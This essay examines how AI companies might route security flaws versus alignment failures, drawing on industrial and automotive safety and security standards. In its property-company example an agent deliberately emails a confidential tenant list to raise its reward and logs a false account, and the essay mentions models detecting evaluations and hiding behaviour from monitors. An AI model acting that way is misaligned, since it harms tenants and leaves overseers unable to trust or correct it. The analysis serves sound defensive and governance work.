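# Security flaws and alignment failures in AI: which team should handle which

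## What separates a security flaw from an alignment failure?

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a computer system that someone can exploit to read or alter data without permission, or to stop the system working. An alignment failure is harmful or unauthorised behaviour that comes from what an AI model learned to pursue in training. It can happen without an attacker or broken software. AI companies usually send reports of vulnerabilities to a security team and complaints about a model's behaviour to somebody else.

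That arrangement worked well enough while models only produced text. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running programs and sending email. When an agent misuses that access, the result can look just like a break-in, even if nobody broke in.

People outside AI companies, even experienced researchers, already struggle to work out where to report a problem, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It also found that developers often keep two or three separate email addresses for different kinds of report. OpenAI, for instance, runs one programme that pays outsiders for security reports and another for safety reports. The security programme opened in April 2023 and had paid out on 409 vulnerabilities by the time the safety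 programme launched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

### Terms

The vocabulary comes from several professions, and some of the words overlap.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker | A chatbot recommends drug doses that its own rules forbid it to discuss |
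| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system | A web form lets any visitor read other customers' orders |
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm; the safety engineer's counterpart of a vulnerability | An agent running a power grid has no record of which lines need maintenance |
| Incident | An event in the world that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation | The agent overloads a worn line and a town loses power |
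| Alignment failure | Harmful or unauthorised behaviour that comes from what the model learned to pursue, with no attacker and no software fault needed | A model that learned to please its raters praises a dangerous plan |
| Goal-directed misbehaviour | An alignment failure in which the model takes several steps towards an end that its developer or user did not want | An agent finds a password, logs in with it and copies files nobody asked for |
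| Deceptive behaviour | A model misleading its users, developers or monitors about what it did or intends | An agent reports the results of a test it never ran |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well on a task by unintended means | A coding model deletes the failing tests and leaves the program as it was |
| Prompt injection | Text that an attacker plants and an AI agent obeys as if it were an instruction | A web page carries a hidden line about forwarding the user's emails, and a shopping agent forwards them |
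| Jailbreak | A prompt by which a user gets a model to do what its rules forbid | A user obtains bomb-making steps by asking for them as a scene in a play |
| Bug bounty | A programme that pays outsiders for reports of qualifying flaws | A company pays a student who showed how to read strangers' chats |
| Triage | Sorting incoming reports by type, severity and owner | A duty engineer marks a report urgent and passes it to the login team |

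"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. Longpre and colleagues use it for any problem, whether or not anyone acted maliciously and whether or not it has caused harm yet. They define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second.

Public catalogues of vulnerabilities use a stricter definition. NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, a page from the US standards institute, quotes a definition that requires a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware, and adds that the remedy typically involves changes to the code. An alignment failure fits this definition poorly because a tendency that a model picked up in training isn't located in any particular line of code. The developer has to retrain the model or restrict what it can access.

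### Three meanings of "safety"

Much of the confusion about which team should handle what comes from the word "safety", which has at least three established uses.

Engineers use "safety" mainly to mean protection from physical harm. A factory press, for example, is safe if it stops when a hand enters it. AI vendors often use the word to cover misuse and objectionable content. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) puts 25 categories of harmful content under safety, and OpenAI describes its safety bounty as covering abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities.

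Researchers have long used "AI safety" to mean something close to alignment. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces that use to the mid-2000s, when discussion centred on hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. Researchers wanted to protect people from these machines and treated human attackers as a side issue.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines safety broadly in its glossary, calling a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through either malicious misuse or malfunction. It defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. Under these definitions, a security breach that hurts someone is also a safety failure.

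A researcher who catches a model lying about its work will see a form headed "safety" and reasonably assume it is the right one, but the company may have designed it for people who got the model to give instructions for making weapons.

### Sorting by intent

People usually separate the two fields by asking whether anyone intended harm. Lin and colleagues at Ohio State University give the fullest statement of this test. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem in this sense requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or misuse it, and a vulnerability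 that the adversary can exploit.

They illustrate the difference with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. If the only danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) computed from the message. Bob computes CRC(*m′*) for the message *m′* he receives, and if the result differs from *S*, he knows that noise has corrupted something. Now suppose that Eve can intercept the message and wants to change it. The checksum formula is public, so she can alter the message and send it with a new checksum, and Bob won't notice. To prevent this, Alice needs a message authentication code *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that she shares with Bob. Eve cannot produce a valid code without the key.

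The best argument for sorting by intent is that an adversary, unlike an accident, adapts to defences, so a measure that works well against accidents may be worthless against an adversary. Teams that specialise in each will know different things, and a company has good reason to want both.

Cisco defines AI security and safety slightly differently. Chang and colleagues describe security as protection from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, but they also include accountability, meaning that people must be able to see, audit and control what an agent does with the permissions they give it. They define safety as systems behaving ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. An agent that abuses its permissions with no attacker present could fall under either definition. The taxonomy is less helpful for classifying such cases. It organises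 technical threats under 19 objectives, all of them attackers' goals, and treats harmful content separately, so an agent that leaks a file on its own initiative has no obvious place in it.

In the Ohio State paper, Lin and colleagues group "misaligned objectives" with software bugs and specification errors as non-malicious failures, and therefore as matters of safety. They write that the adversary in such cases is often complexity, uncertainty or an incomplete understanding of how the system behaves. That seems right for many alignment failures. A chatbot that flatters its users because raters preferred flattery is not acting maliciously, and ordinary testing can reveal the flattery.

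Goal-directed misbehaviour is harder to classify. Nobody is attacking the system, which suggests a safety problem. But it also resembles a security problem because the model, like Eve and unlike noise, chooses its steps to reach a goal, may try another route if the first is blocked, and may give a false account of what it did.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), also divides severe risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, but it reaches nearly the opposite answer. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. A mistake has no adversary, and the system causes harm without recognising that it would, as when an agent burns out a transmission line because it lacked the maintenance record. The paper argues that standard safety engineering deals well with mistakes. For misalignment, it recommends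 a second line of defence borrowed from computer security, with access controls and monitoring that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

Some may object that a model has no "intent", and that the word assumes a theory of machine minds. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that the system causes "knowingly" against its developer's intent, and they concede that they use "know" very broadly. Their definition includes harm from a learned, instinctive bias, and harm by a model that learned in training to believe that the developer is wrong and the harmful act is good. It also includes harm that the model makes no attempt to hide, so deception is only one part of misalignment as they define it.

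But the choice of defence depends on whether the behaviour changes in response to it, which we can judge without settling what goes on in a model's mind. There is evidence that behaviour can change in this way. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal may teach the model to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. A pre-release test can then fail in the way Alice's checksum failed against Eve. The intent test classes these cases with accidents, which is a poor answer even by its own standard, because the test was meant to separate accidents from adversaries so that each could be met with the right tools.

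### Sorting by effect

Under the rival test, an incident is classified by what happened to the system or its data, regardless of motive. Any leak of confidential information is then a security matter, because confidentiality failed.

Data protection authorities already work this way. *Personal data breaches*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers both accidental and deliberate causes. Its examples include access by an unauthorised outsider and personal data sent to the wrong recipient.

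The clearest official statement on AI agents is the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards body. It lists the security risks peculiar to agents. Some come from attacks through the data that a model learns from or reads, and some from backdoors deliberately placed in a model. Others come from "uncompromised models" whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example because they pursue misaligned objectives or game the specification of a task, which is close to reward hacking. NIST says such models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The document is a non-binding call for comments, but it shows that NIST counts some alignment failures as security risks.

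Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, also defines failures by their effects. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) defines security failures as those in which an agent loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, and safety failures as those that often harm users or society, such as when two users receive different quality of service without explanation. However, its example of a security failure involves a "threat actor" who alters what the system is trying to do.

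Sorting problems by effect has the advantage that someone can usually see the effect, but it misses deceptive behaviour that leaks nothing and breaks nothing. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although the system "knows" they are incorrect. One could call this a loss of integrity, but security teams normally use that word for tampering with data or systems, not for a model that lies. A team also can't choose a repair from the effect alone, because the repair depends on the cause.

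### One leaked file, four causes

Suppose a property company gives an AI agent access to its shared files and mailbox, and asks it to clear a backlog of enquiries. A manager later finds that the agent has emailed a stranger a confidential list of tenants who are behind on their rent. The email would look the same under any of four explanations.

An attacker may have hidden a line in the stranger's enquiry telling any AI that read it to attach the arrears list, and the agent complied. This is prompt injection, a security matter under both tests, and the company's security team would usually handle it. Vendors' labels vary, however. OpenAI accepts reports of such hijacking through its safety bounty and may reroute reports between its two programmes.

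Alternatively, a permission check may have been broken. The file store should have refused the agent access to the list, but a programming error let the request through, and the agent attached the list as it would any other document. Nobody attacked the system, but the security team would usually also handle this case, because an attacker could use the same error later. Under a strict reading of the intent test, the case would go to another team, since Lin and colleagues count software bugs among the non-malicious failures. Security teams evidently do not apply the test that strictly, and consider what an attacker could do with a weakness even if no attacker has appeared.

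The third possibility is that the model misread the request. An employee told the agent to send "the list" to Mr Hale, meaning a list of vacant flats, and the agent chose the wrong list and the wrong Mr Hale. Shah and colleagues would call this a mistake. It would usually go to whoever is responsible for product quality. It would usually also go to the privacy officer, because the ICO's *What is an accidental personal information breach?* gives an email to the wrong person as an example of an accidental breach.

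Finally, the model may have judged that sending the file would raise its score. In training, it earned a reward for every enquiry it closed. The stranger had asked an innocent but awkward question about the building's finances, and the arrears list would answer it. The model wrote in its working notes that the list was confidential, but sent it anyway and wrote in the activity log that it had sent a public brochure. This is reward hacking and goal-directed misbehaviour, and the false log entry makes it deceptive behaviour too.

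| Cause | By intent | By effect | Team that would usually receive it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Security | Security | Security | Stop the agent obeying text from outsiders |
| Broken permission check | Safety, read strictly | Security | Security | Correct the code |
| Misread request | Safety | Security | Product quality, with privacy | Improve the model; ask before sending |
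| Pursuit of a score | Safety, though the behaviour is purposeful | Security | The developer's alignment or model-behaviour team, if the report gets that far | Change the training; restrict and monitor the agent |

The last of these reports has the furthest to go to reach an alignment team, because the property company doesn't have one. Its security staff would look for an intruder and a broken check, find neither, and might well close the case. If they complained to the model's developer, a support desk could record the episode as a poor answer, particularly if everyone believed the false log entry and thought the agent had attached the wrong document by accident.

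Sorting by effect would at least bring all four cases to people who can cut off the agent's access and find out who has the list. They would still need someone who can tell a misreading from a pursuit of reward, which is often difficult when a report first comes in. The distinction matters for every other customer of the same model. Restricting access to the arrears list stops this leak, but an agent that learned to close enquiries by any means will also take shortcuts in its next task, and those may not involve a file.

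## How do industrial standards join separate safety and security work?

Factories and chemical plants have employed separate safety and security staff for far longer than AI companies have. For most of that time this separation did little harm, because a stuck valve and an intruder at the fence are different problems. Once plants connected their control systems to networks, an intruder in another country could make a valve stick, and standards writers had to work out how the two groups should deal with each other.

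Many of these standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national committees. IEC 61508 is its main standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. IEC 62443 covers protecting industrial control systems from attack.

### Two ideas of risk

IEC 61508 has seven parts, and industries from rail to healthcare have adapted it to their own needs, according to *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020). An engineer who follows it lists the ways the equipment could hurt someone and estimates how likely and how severe each is. If a risk is too high, the engineer adds a safety function, such as a sensor and valve that cut off the feed to a reactor when the pressure rises too far.

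The standard then ties the reliability of that function to the size of the risk. Suppose the pressure in the reactor rises dangerously once in ten years, and the company will accept an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The highest acceptable probability that the safety function fails when needed, *PFD*, is then

*PFD* = (1/20,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.0005

or one failure in 2,000 demands. IEC 61508 groups such probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). This one falls in SIL 3, which runs from 0.0001 to 0.001.

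IEC 62443 also has levels, but they describe the attacker. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) summarises them as ranging from incidental manipulation up to highly skilled groups with extensive resources. The part on risk assessment, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), requires users to divide a plant's control system into zones and the connections between them, called conduits. Users then assess the risk for each zone and conduit and set a target level. A safety controller might get its own zone, with a single guarded connection to the rest of the plant.

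Nobody can do the reactor calculation for an attack, because no reliable figure exists for how often a determined person will find an unknown weakness. Safety analysts weigh severity against likelihood, whereas security analysts assume that an incident will eventually happen, according to Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* (2024), a trade column. This matters because, if engineers cannot establish how likely a component is to fail dangerously, the usual rule is to treat the failure as certain and rely on something else, as Hunter (2019) explains in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, a posting to a mailing list for safety engineers.

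The two professions also have different histories. Replying to Hunter, Ladkin (2019) described safety staff in process plants as engineers who could trace an accident back through combinations of failures, and security staff as people with radios, flashlights and dogs who checked fences and locks. Neither group easily accommodates people who talk about software vulnerabilities. Ladkin thinks the technical methods are closer than the cultures, because engineers' diagrams of possible failures are essentially the same as security analysts' diagrams of possible attacks.

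Since its 2010 edition, IEC 61508 has required engineers to consider "malevolent or unauthorised action" when they look for hazards, but it leaves security measures to other standards. IEC keeps this division in the third edition, whose scope statement refers readers to IEC 62443 for security and to the guide IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety and security.

### Two teams side by side

That guide is IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), which gives 30 pages of advice on using the two standards together. The committee responsible for it had become worried that security incidents could affect safety functions, and asked whether companies should manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate". Vocabulary was also an obstacle, and about five of the 30 pages cover common terms that have more than one definition.

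The committee chose something close to cooperation. Hunter, a member of the drafting group giving a personal view, wrote that integrating the two kinds of risk management would be good but isn't practical. According to Ladkin, some other members wanted to keep the two fully separate.

IEC TR 63069 defines the safety domain as the safety activities that "assigned persons or organizations" carry out under IEC 61508, together with their results. It defines the security domain the same way for IEC 62443. Each domain is therefore a body of work with an owner, and both can include the same controller. Nobody has to decide whether a machine or failure is a safety matter before examining it.

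*セキュリティに関する標準化動向* ("Trends in security standardisation"), a set of slides by Mitsubishi Electric engineer 神余, describes the process. Safety staff assess possible harm to people and the environment, work out which safety functions the plant needs, and design them. In parallel, security staff assess threats to availability, integrity and confidentiality and choose protections. The safety team's results feed into the security assessment, and safety experts support the security team. The teams resolve conflicts between their requirements in the system specification. For example, stronger encryption keys improve security but slow a safety function's response.

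According to *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams* (Tahara, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), the guide recommends that experts share and review conflicts during planning, development, operation and maintenance. Either side can cause a conflict. Security restrictions on communication may delay a plant shutdown, and an extra safety feature may give attackers a new way in.

The guide also places both risk assessments inside a wider, higher-level one and includes a trade-off analysis. Some such step is necessary because neither team can settle a dispute between them using only its own figures. When a safety engineer reports how many milliseconds encryption adds and a security analyst reports what sort of attacker it keeps out, somebody else has to compare the two.

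Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, used an airport to explain why separate specialists aren't enough. An availability specialist wants the terminal open all night so people can reach the vending machines. A security specialist wants it open only when a guard is on duty. Each has done the job properly, but their demands conflict, and Ladkin asked where any standard requires someone to compare them and resolve the conflict.

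The trade-off analysis is a partial answer, but the guide is a technical report with no binding requirements. 神余 explains that the committee published it in this form because it couldn't state any. Tahara and colleagues add that the guide does not adequately show how teams should coordinate. *Framework for safety and security*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, describes a forthcoming version of the guide. This will be a technical specification with the same number, containing requirements as well as recommendations. Work on the specification began in April 2025.

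### Assuming that security works

The guide uses a "security environment" to let the two teams work in parallel, so the safety team can start before every security question is answered. IEC defines this environment as an area in which "all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Safety engineers may then do their analysis on the assumption that attacks have been dealt with.

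Hunter quotes and explains three guiding principles that support this arrangement. First, security measures should protect safety functions, and engineers should evaluate those functions assuming the measures work. Second, safety work must not undermine security, as it might if an attacker obtained an emergency password or if engineers delayed a software update to keep a safety system stable. Third, security measures must not disrupt safety functions. A faulty update could cause security software to block a safety function as if it were an attack, and a penetration test on a running plant could trigger a shutdown.

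Critics have concentrated on the first principle, but there is a decent argument for it. The figure of 0.0005 in the reactor example covers worn sensors and sticking valves, and is meaningless if an attacker can rewrite the controller. An engineer who assumed no security would have to treat every networked safety function as certain to fail, and could never finish the analysis. Hunter takes the principle to mean that the two teams should satisfy themselves that they have minimised the security risk before proceeding.

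Ladkin objects that the guide doesn't require anyone to check whether the security assessment was complete, which he calls "inappropriately rash". He describes the method as assessing the security risks, naming the chosen protections the security environment, and then doing the safety analysis as usual on the assumption that they work. He prefers the approach of the telecommunications standards body ETSI, which attaches an explicit list of threats and attackers to the security environment, so a safety engineer can at least see what is missing. Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, more bluntly calls the guide misleading about what safety-critical systems need.

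Ladkin has the stronger argument. Hunter concedes that newly discovered weaknesses limit how far anyone can trust the protections over time, and a team can't revise an assumption in response to a new threat unless it wrote down which threats the assumption covered.

OPC UA Safety, a specification from the OPC Foundation for sending safety messages between industrial machines, leaves security to others. It uses checksums to detect corrupted messages, but these would not stop an attacker. The specification sets no security requirements. It calls for an "appropriate security environment" in the finished plant and leaves the threat analysis to whoever builds it. Its compliance tests also omit security, on the assumption that the underlying communication layer is already secure enough. This division of labour is reasonable if the builder acts on the requirement, but no one will have dealt with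 attackers if the builder assumes that a product with "safety" in its name already does so.

### Triton

In 2017, attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the computer that engineers used to program its safety system. From there they installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers designed to shut down the plant if the process became dangerous. The malware could change what those controllers did. An attacker who disabled the controllers and then tampered with the process could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

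The attack failed by luck. In August some of the controllers found an inconsistency in their own programs and shut down part of the plant, and investigators then found the malware. They also found that the controllers' physical key switches had been left in the position that permits reprogramming. That is an ordinary maintenance habit if faults are the only concern, but it is a serious lapse when an attacker could use it to reprogram the controllers.

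Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, later said that the safety system had also caused a shutdown in June, before the one in August, and that the people who examined it had treated it as a mechanical problem. They looked for what had broken, as a safety team normally does, and the attackers stayed in the network for another two months.

Engineers learned to keep safety controllers on well-guarded networks, to lock the key switches, and to treat an unexplained shutdown as a possible attack. Hunter cites the Saudi attack to support another rule, that engineers must assume an attacker who exploits a weakness in a safety system could cause a dangerous failure, even though the attacker won't necessarily cause one.

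IEC TR 63069 has a clause on incident response, but its terms would not have helped much in June. IEC defines incident handling as everything from detecting and reporting to learning from "security incidents". That process begins once somebody suspects a security incident, and in June nobody did. The property company in the earlier example would have the opposite problem, because security staff would look for an attacker who didn't exist.

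### The locked-out operator

Specialists in the field distinguish four ways in which safety and security can affect each other.

| Interaction | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | One holds only if the other does | A shutdown controller protects nobody if an attacker can rewrite it |
| Reinforcement | One measure serves both | A separate network for the safety controller limits both faults and intruders |
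| Antagonism, or conflict | A measure for one weakens the other | Encryption delays a shutdown signal |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | A handrail on the stairs and the password on the payroll system |

Triton was a case of dependency. A single measure can also create more than one of these relations. An emergency stop protects workers, but *Safety and Security* (Hollerer, Kastner and Sauter, 2023) points out that misuse of safety functions can harm availability. An attacker who only wants to halt production may therefore find the emergency stop the easiest way to do it.

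Conflict is the hardest to manage. For example, an operator may try to reduce the feed from the control-room screen as pressure rises in the reactor, but mistype the password three times and be locked out for fifteen minutes. The lock has worked as security intended, since it would also have blocked an intruder guessing passwords. The automatic safety function needs no password and should still cut off the feed if the pressure reaches the limit. Until then, however, the operator can only watch, and the plant is relying entirely on a device that fails once in 2,000 demands.

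When access controls conflict with an operator's need to control the equipment, the standards favour the operator. IEC defines the "essential functions" in IEC 62443 as those needed to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. They include automatic shutdown and the operator's ability to see and control the equipment. The part of IEC 62443 on system requirements does not allow access controls to prevent essential functions, and forbids locking the accounts that operators need for them, even temporarily. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment from CENELEC, also lists support for essential functions first among the common constraints on individual components.

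A designer might let anyone at the control-room desk reduce the feed without logging in, and make up for the missing password with a locked door, a staffed room and an alarm that sounds whenever somebody uses the control. But attackers can use emergency access too, and if anyone can bypass a lock in an emergency, people have a reason to claim one falsely. The second guiding principle exists because of these risks.

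Designers won't foresee every such clash, so Control Global's columnist, Ian Verhappen, argues that every organisation needs a default for when operators can't call someone else to decide, such as in the middle of the night. The organisation could put safety first and rely on the zones to contain an attacker, put security first and accept that the safety system may shut down the plant, or hand control to the operator. Verhappen would choose safety. That default works for a reactor because everyone knows what a safe state looks like. For an AI agent, cutting off its access would usually satisfy both teams, unless people depend on whatever the agent is running.

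### Does cooperation work in practice?

There is little direct evidence. In the most useful study, Tahara and colleagues questioned seven people at five large Japanese industrial equipment suppliers in January 2025 about how their safety teams and product security teams worked together.

Most of the companies considered safety from the earliest planning but security only after deciding what the product should do. The person at company B said, "We do not do it together". Changes after delivery were unpopular because they meant paying to test the product for certification again. Some interviewees reported few open conflicts, because the teams assessed risks separately and so never discovered them, and because security staff found it hard to argue once somebody had raised a danger to people.

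When conflicts did arise, people could find a sensible compromise. Company A wanted to encrypt its communications but couldn't risk even a momentary stop, so it settled for hashing, which leaves messages readable but reveals whether someone has altered them. The larger difficulty was finding people who understood both safety and security. The interviewee at Company A described the staff as experts "100:0 or 0:100", never 60:40. Company C trained its quality department in product security but rarely trained security staff in safety.

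Tahara and colleagues propose that the teams keep working separately and take each conflict to a shared forum, with a manager formally responsible for bringing the teams together. The forum would start as a small task force reporting directly to management and later become a permanent organisation across departments. One interviewee at company C also preferred separate but well-connected operations over a forced merger. But the study is small, and the interviewers took notes without recording. It is better evidence about why cooperation fails than about whether the proposal works, because nobody measured whether companies whose teams cooperated more had fewer accidents or breaches.

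*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework* offers a more technical version of the same idea. The two teams gather evidence independently but link specific safety and security requirements, and a probabilistic model represents how those requirements affect each other. The example links requirements from IEC 61508 and a security standard called Common Criteria, which shows that teams can write such links down but not that busy engineers would keep them up to date.

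Official attempts to coordinate safety and security more closely have also had mixed results. IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), a specification for coordinating the two throughout a system's life, was withdrawn in January 2025 after a little over four years.

### Could a model count as an insider?

Standards for particular industries mostly deal with human attackers. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that are relevant to a machine's safety controls. It covers seven groups of protections, including user identification, control over what users may do, system integrity and timely response to events, and considers how each could affect those controls. Its stated focus is "intentional malicious actions", but it excludes physical tampering such as rewiring a safety switch.

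The nuclear industry's standard, IEC 62859, *Requirements for coordinating safety and cybersecurity* (2016), is stricter still. It helps plants fit security into control systems designed around safety, avoid conflicts between the two, and find measures that serve both. It also covers responsibilities, coordination between staff while the plant is running, and emergencies. But it limits cybersecurity to malicious acts and leaves accidental failures and most human errors to other documents.

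IEC TR 63069 takes its definition of an attack from a 2009 part of IEC 62443. The definition covers any deliberate and intelligent attempt to evade security and violate a system's policy. A note extends it to the "inside attack", in which an entity with legitimate access to a system uses that access in a way that whoever granted it didn't approve. The wording doesn't require the entity to be human, so it could cover a model that misbehaves on its own initiative.

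The agent that emailed the arrears list fits this rather well if it was pursuing a score. It had permission to open the file, used that permission in a way nobody had approved, and wrote a false log entry that would mislead anyone checking. A security team would treat an employee who leaks a file to earn a bonus as an insider threat, even if the employee had no interest in violating a policy. The same applies to an agent that was only trying to close an enquiry. Following Shah and colleagues' advice to treat a model as an untrusted insider therefore requires less change to existing security practice than it may seem to.

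The definition doesn't cover every alignment failure. An agent that confused one list with another made no deliberate attempt, and a chatbot that flatters its users hasn't misused any access. Even for the score-seeking agent, the answer depends on which document a company uses. The machinery specification omits the note about insiders from its definition of an attack, although its introduction mentions internal threats. Under the nuclear standard, someone would have to argue that the agent was malicious.

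The safety team might not pick up what the security team left, either. The IEC takes its definition of harm from IEC 61508, which restricts it to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. If the same agent ran a reactor, IEC 61508 would require engineers to consider its unauthorised actions, malicious or not. The standard would not cover a leaked list of tenants. Even where the harm is physical, an analysis focused on broken parts and unauthorised acts can miss a system that works exactly as designed. Carmakers met this problem when they began to let software steer.

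## How did carmakers cover failures with neither a fault nor an attacker?

Carmakers have three standards for dangerous behaviour by a car's electronics, one for each type of cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers cars that are dangerous even when they work exactly as their engineers built them.

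### How the gap appeared

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, a version of IEC 61508 for cars, in 2011 and revised it in 2018. The part on management, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), covers hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. It excludes their "nominal performance", meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. An older scope statement, which the British standards body BSI reproduces, applies the exclusion even to brakes and adaptive cruise control.

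Testing against written requirements makes sense for an ordinary brake, because engineers can specify how quickly it must stop the car. It makes less sense for a camera that has to recognise whatever is on the road. Nobody can list everything that might appear there, so a car could have no faults and satisfy every written requirement, yet still hit a sofa lying in the road because its camera didn't recognise it.

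ISO/PAS 21448 was the first document to deal with such cases. ISO (2019) issued it in January of that year as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard, and withdrew it in June 2022 when the full standard appeared. That standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or in performance. The specification is insufficient if, for example, engineers told a car to brake for vehicles and pedestrians but forgot about deer. Performance is insufficient if the car should brake for pedestrians but misses one in a dark coat.

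ISO 21448 is meant for functions that need accurate information about the car's surroundings, such as emergency braking and automated driving. It also covers misuse that a carmaker could reasonably foresee, which might include a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually brakes by itself. It doesn't cover airbags and other established functions that engineers already know how to test.

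Security developed separately. In 2015, researchers remotely hacked a Jeep Cherokee with a reporter inside. *Automotive Cybersecurity*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes this and other demonstrations (Lautenbach, 2025). The engineering association SAE International published a cybersecurity guidebook, J3061, in 2016. ISO and SAE replaced it with ISO/SAE 21434 in August 2021.

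Carmakers adopted the new standard, ISO/SAE 21434, quickly because UN Regulation 155 requires them to manage cybersecurity risks before they can get approval for new vehicles. The regulation has applied in full since July 2024 and binds at least 54 countries. It doesn't require the standard, but following it is a good way to show at least partial compliance.

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Published |
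|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics | How well a working system performs | 2011, revised 2018 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity risks to a vehicle's electronics, from concept to decommissioning | Safety as such; specific technical solutions | 2021 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance | Faults under ISO 26262; cybersecurity threats; deliberate abuse of a feature | 2019 as a specification, 2022 as a standard |

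ISO began studying a working draft of a second edition of ISO 21448 in July 2026, with the same exclusions.

These boundaries work well when a danger has a single cause, but mixed cases are harder. For example, someone could exploit a weakness in a car's perception by sticking a patterned poster over a road sign, without touching the car's software. *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* describes functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity as coupled, and warns that most methods still analyse them independently.

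### How each team rates a danger

Safety engineers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) while the system is still a concept. They rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. A higher controllability rating means the harm is harder to avoid, and at C3 the driver or others at risk could hardly avoid it.

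Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest), which sets how strictly engineers must develop and check the system. Only S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. Below ASIL A, the standard sets no safety requirements, and engineers follow ordinary quality management.

Suppose a car fails to brake for stopped traffic on a motorway. An engineer might choose S3 because people could die, E4 because motorway driving is common, and C2 because most drivers would brake for themselves. Together these ratings give ASIL C. If the engineer expected drivers to rely on the car and look away, C3 would be the better rating, which would raise the result to ASIL D.

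Security engineers use a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). They identify what an attacker might target, describe the threats, and trace the steps an attacker would take. They then rate how feasible the attack is and how it would affect safety, finances, operation and privacy. A matrix combines the feasibility and impact ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides how to treat the risk.

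One way to rate feasibility is to add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires. An attack that takes a day scores 0 for time, and one that takes more than six months scores 19. A total below 14 means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low feasibility.

HARA therefore depends partly on how often something happens, while this form of TARA considers how hard an attack would be to carry out. Using difficulty partly avoids the problem with the reactor calculation, because nobody has to estimate how many people want to tamper with a car's brakes.

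### What the teams have to tell each other

*Threat/Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Agrawal, Achuthan and colleagues, 2021) points out that hazard analysis (HARA) doesn't consider how an attack would affect safety, and threat analysis (TARA) doesn't consider every aspect of functional safety. The teams doing these analyses therefore need some of each other's results.

ISO 26262 requires companies to consider effective communication channels with related disciplines, such as cybersecurity. Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a posting to the safety engineers' mailing list, found it interesting that this requirement appears under safety culture. ISO/SAE 21434 has a similar requirement for security teams. *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci) matches clause 5.4.3 of ISO/SAE 21434, on information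 sharing, with clause 5.4.2.3 of ISO 26262's management part. It also counts 15 citations of ISO 26262 in ISO/SAE 21434, more than of any other standard.

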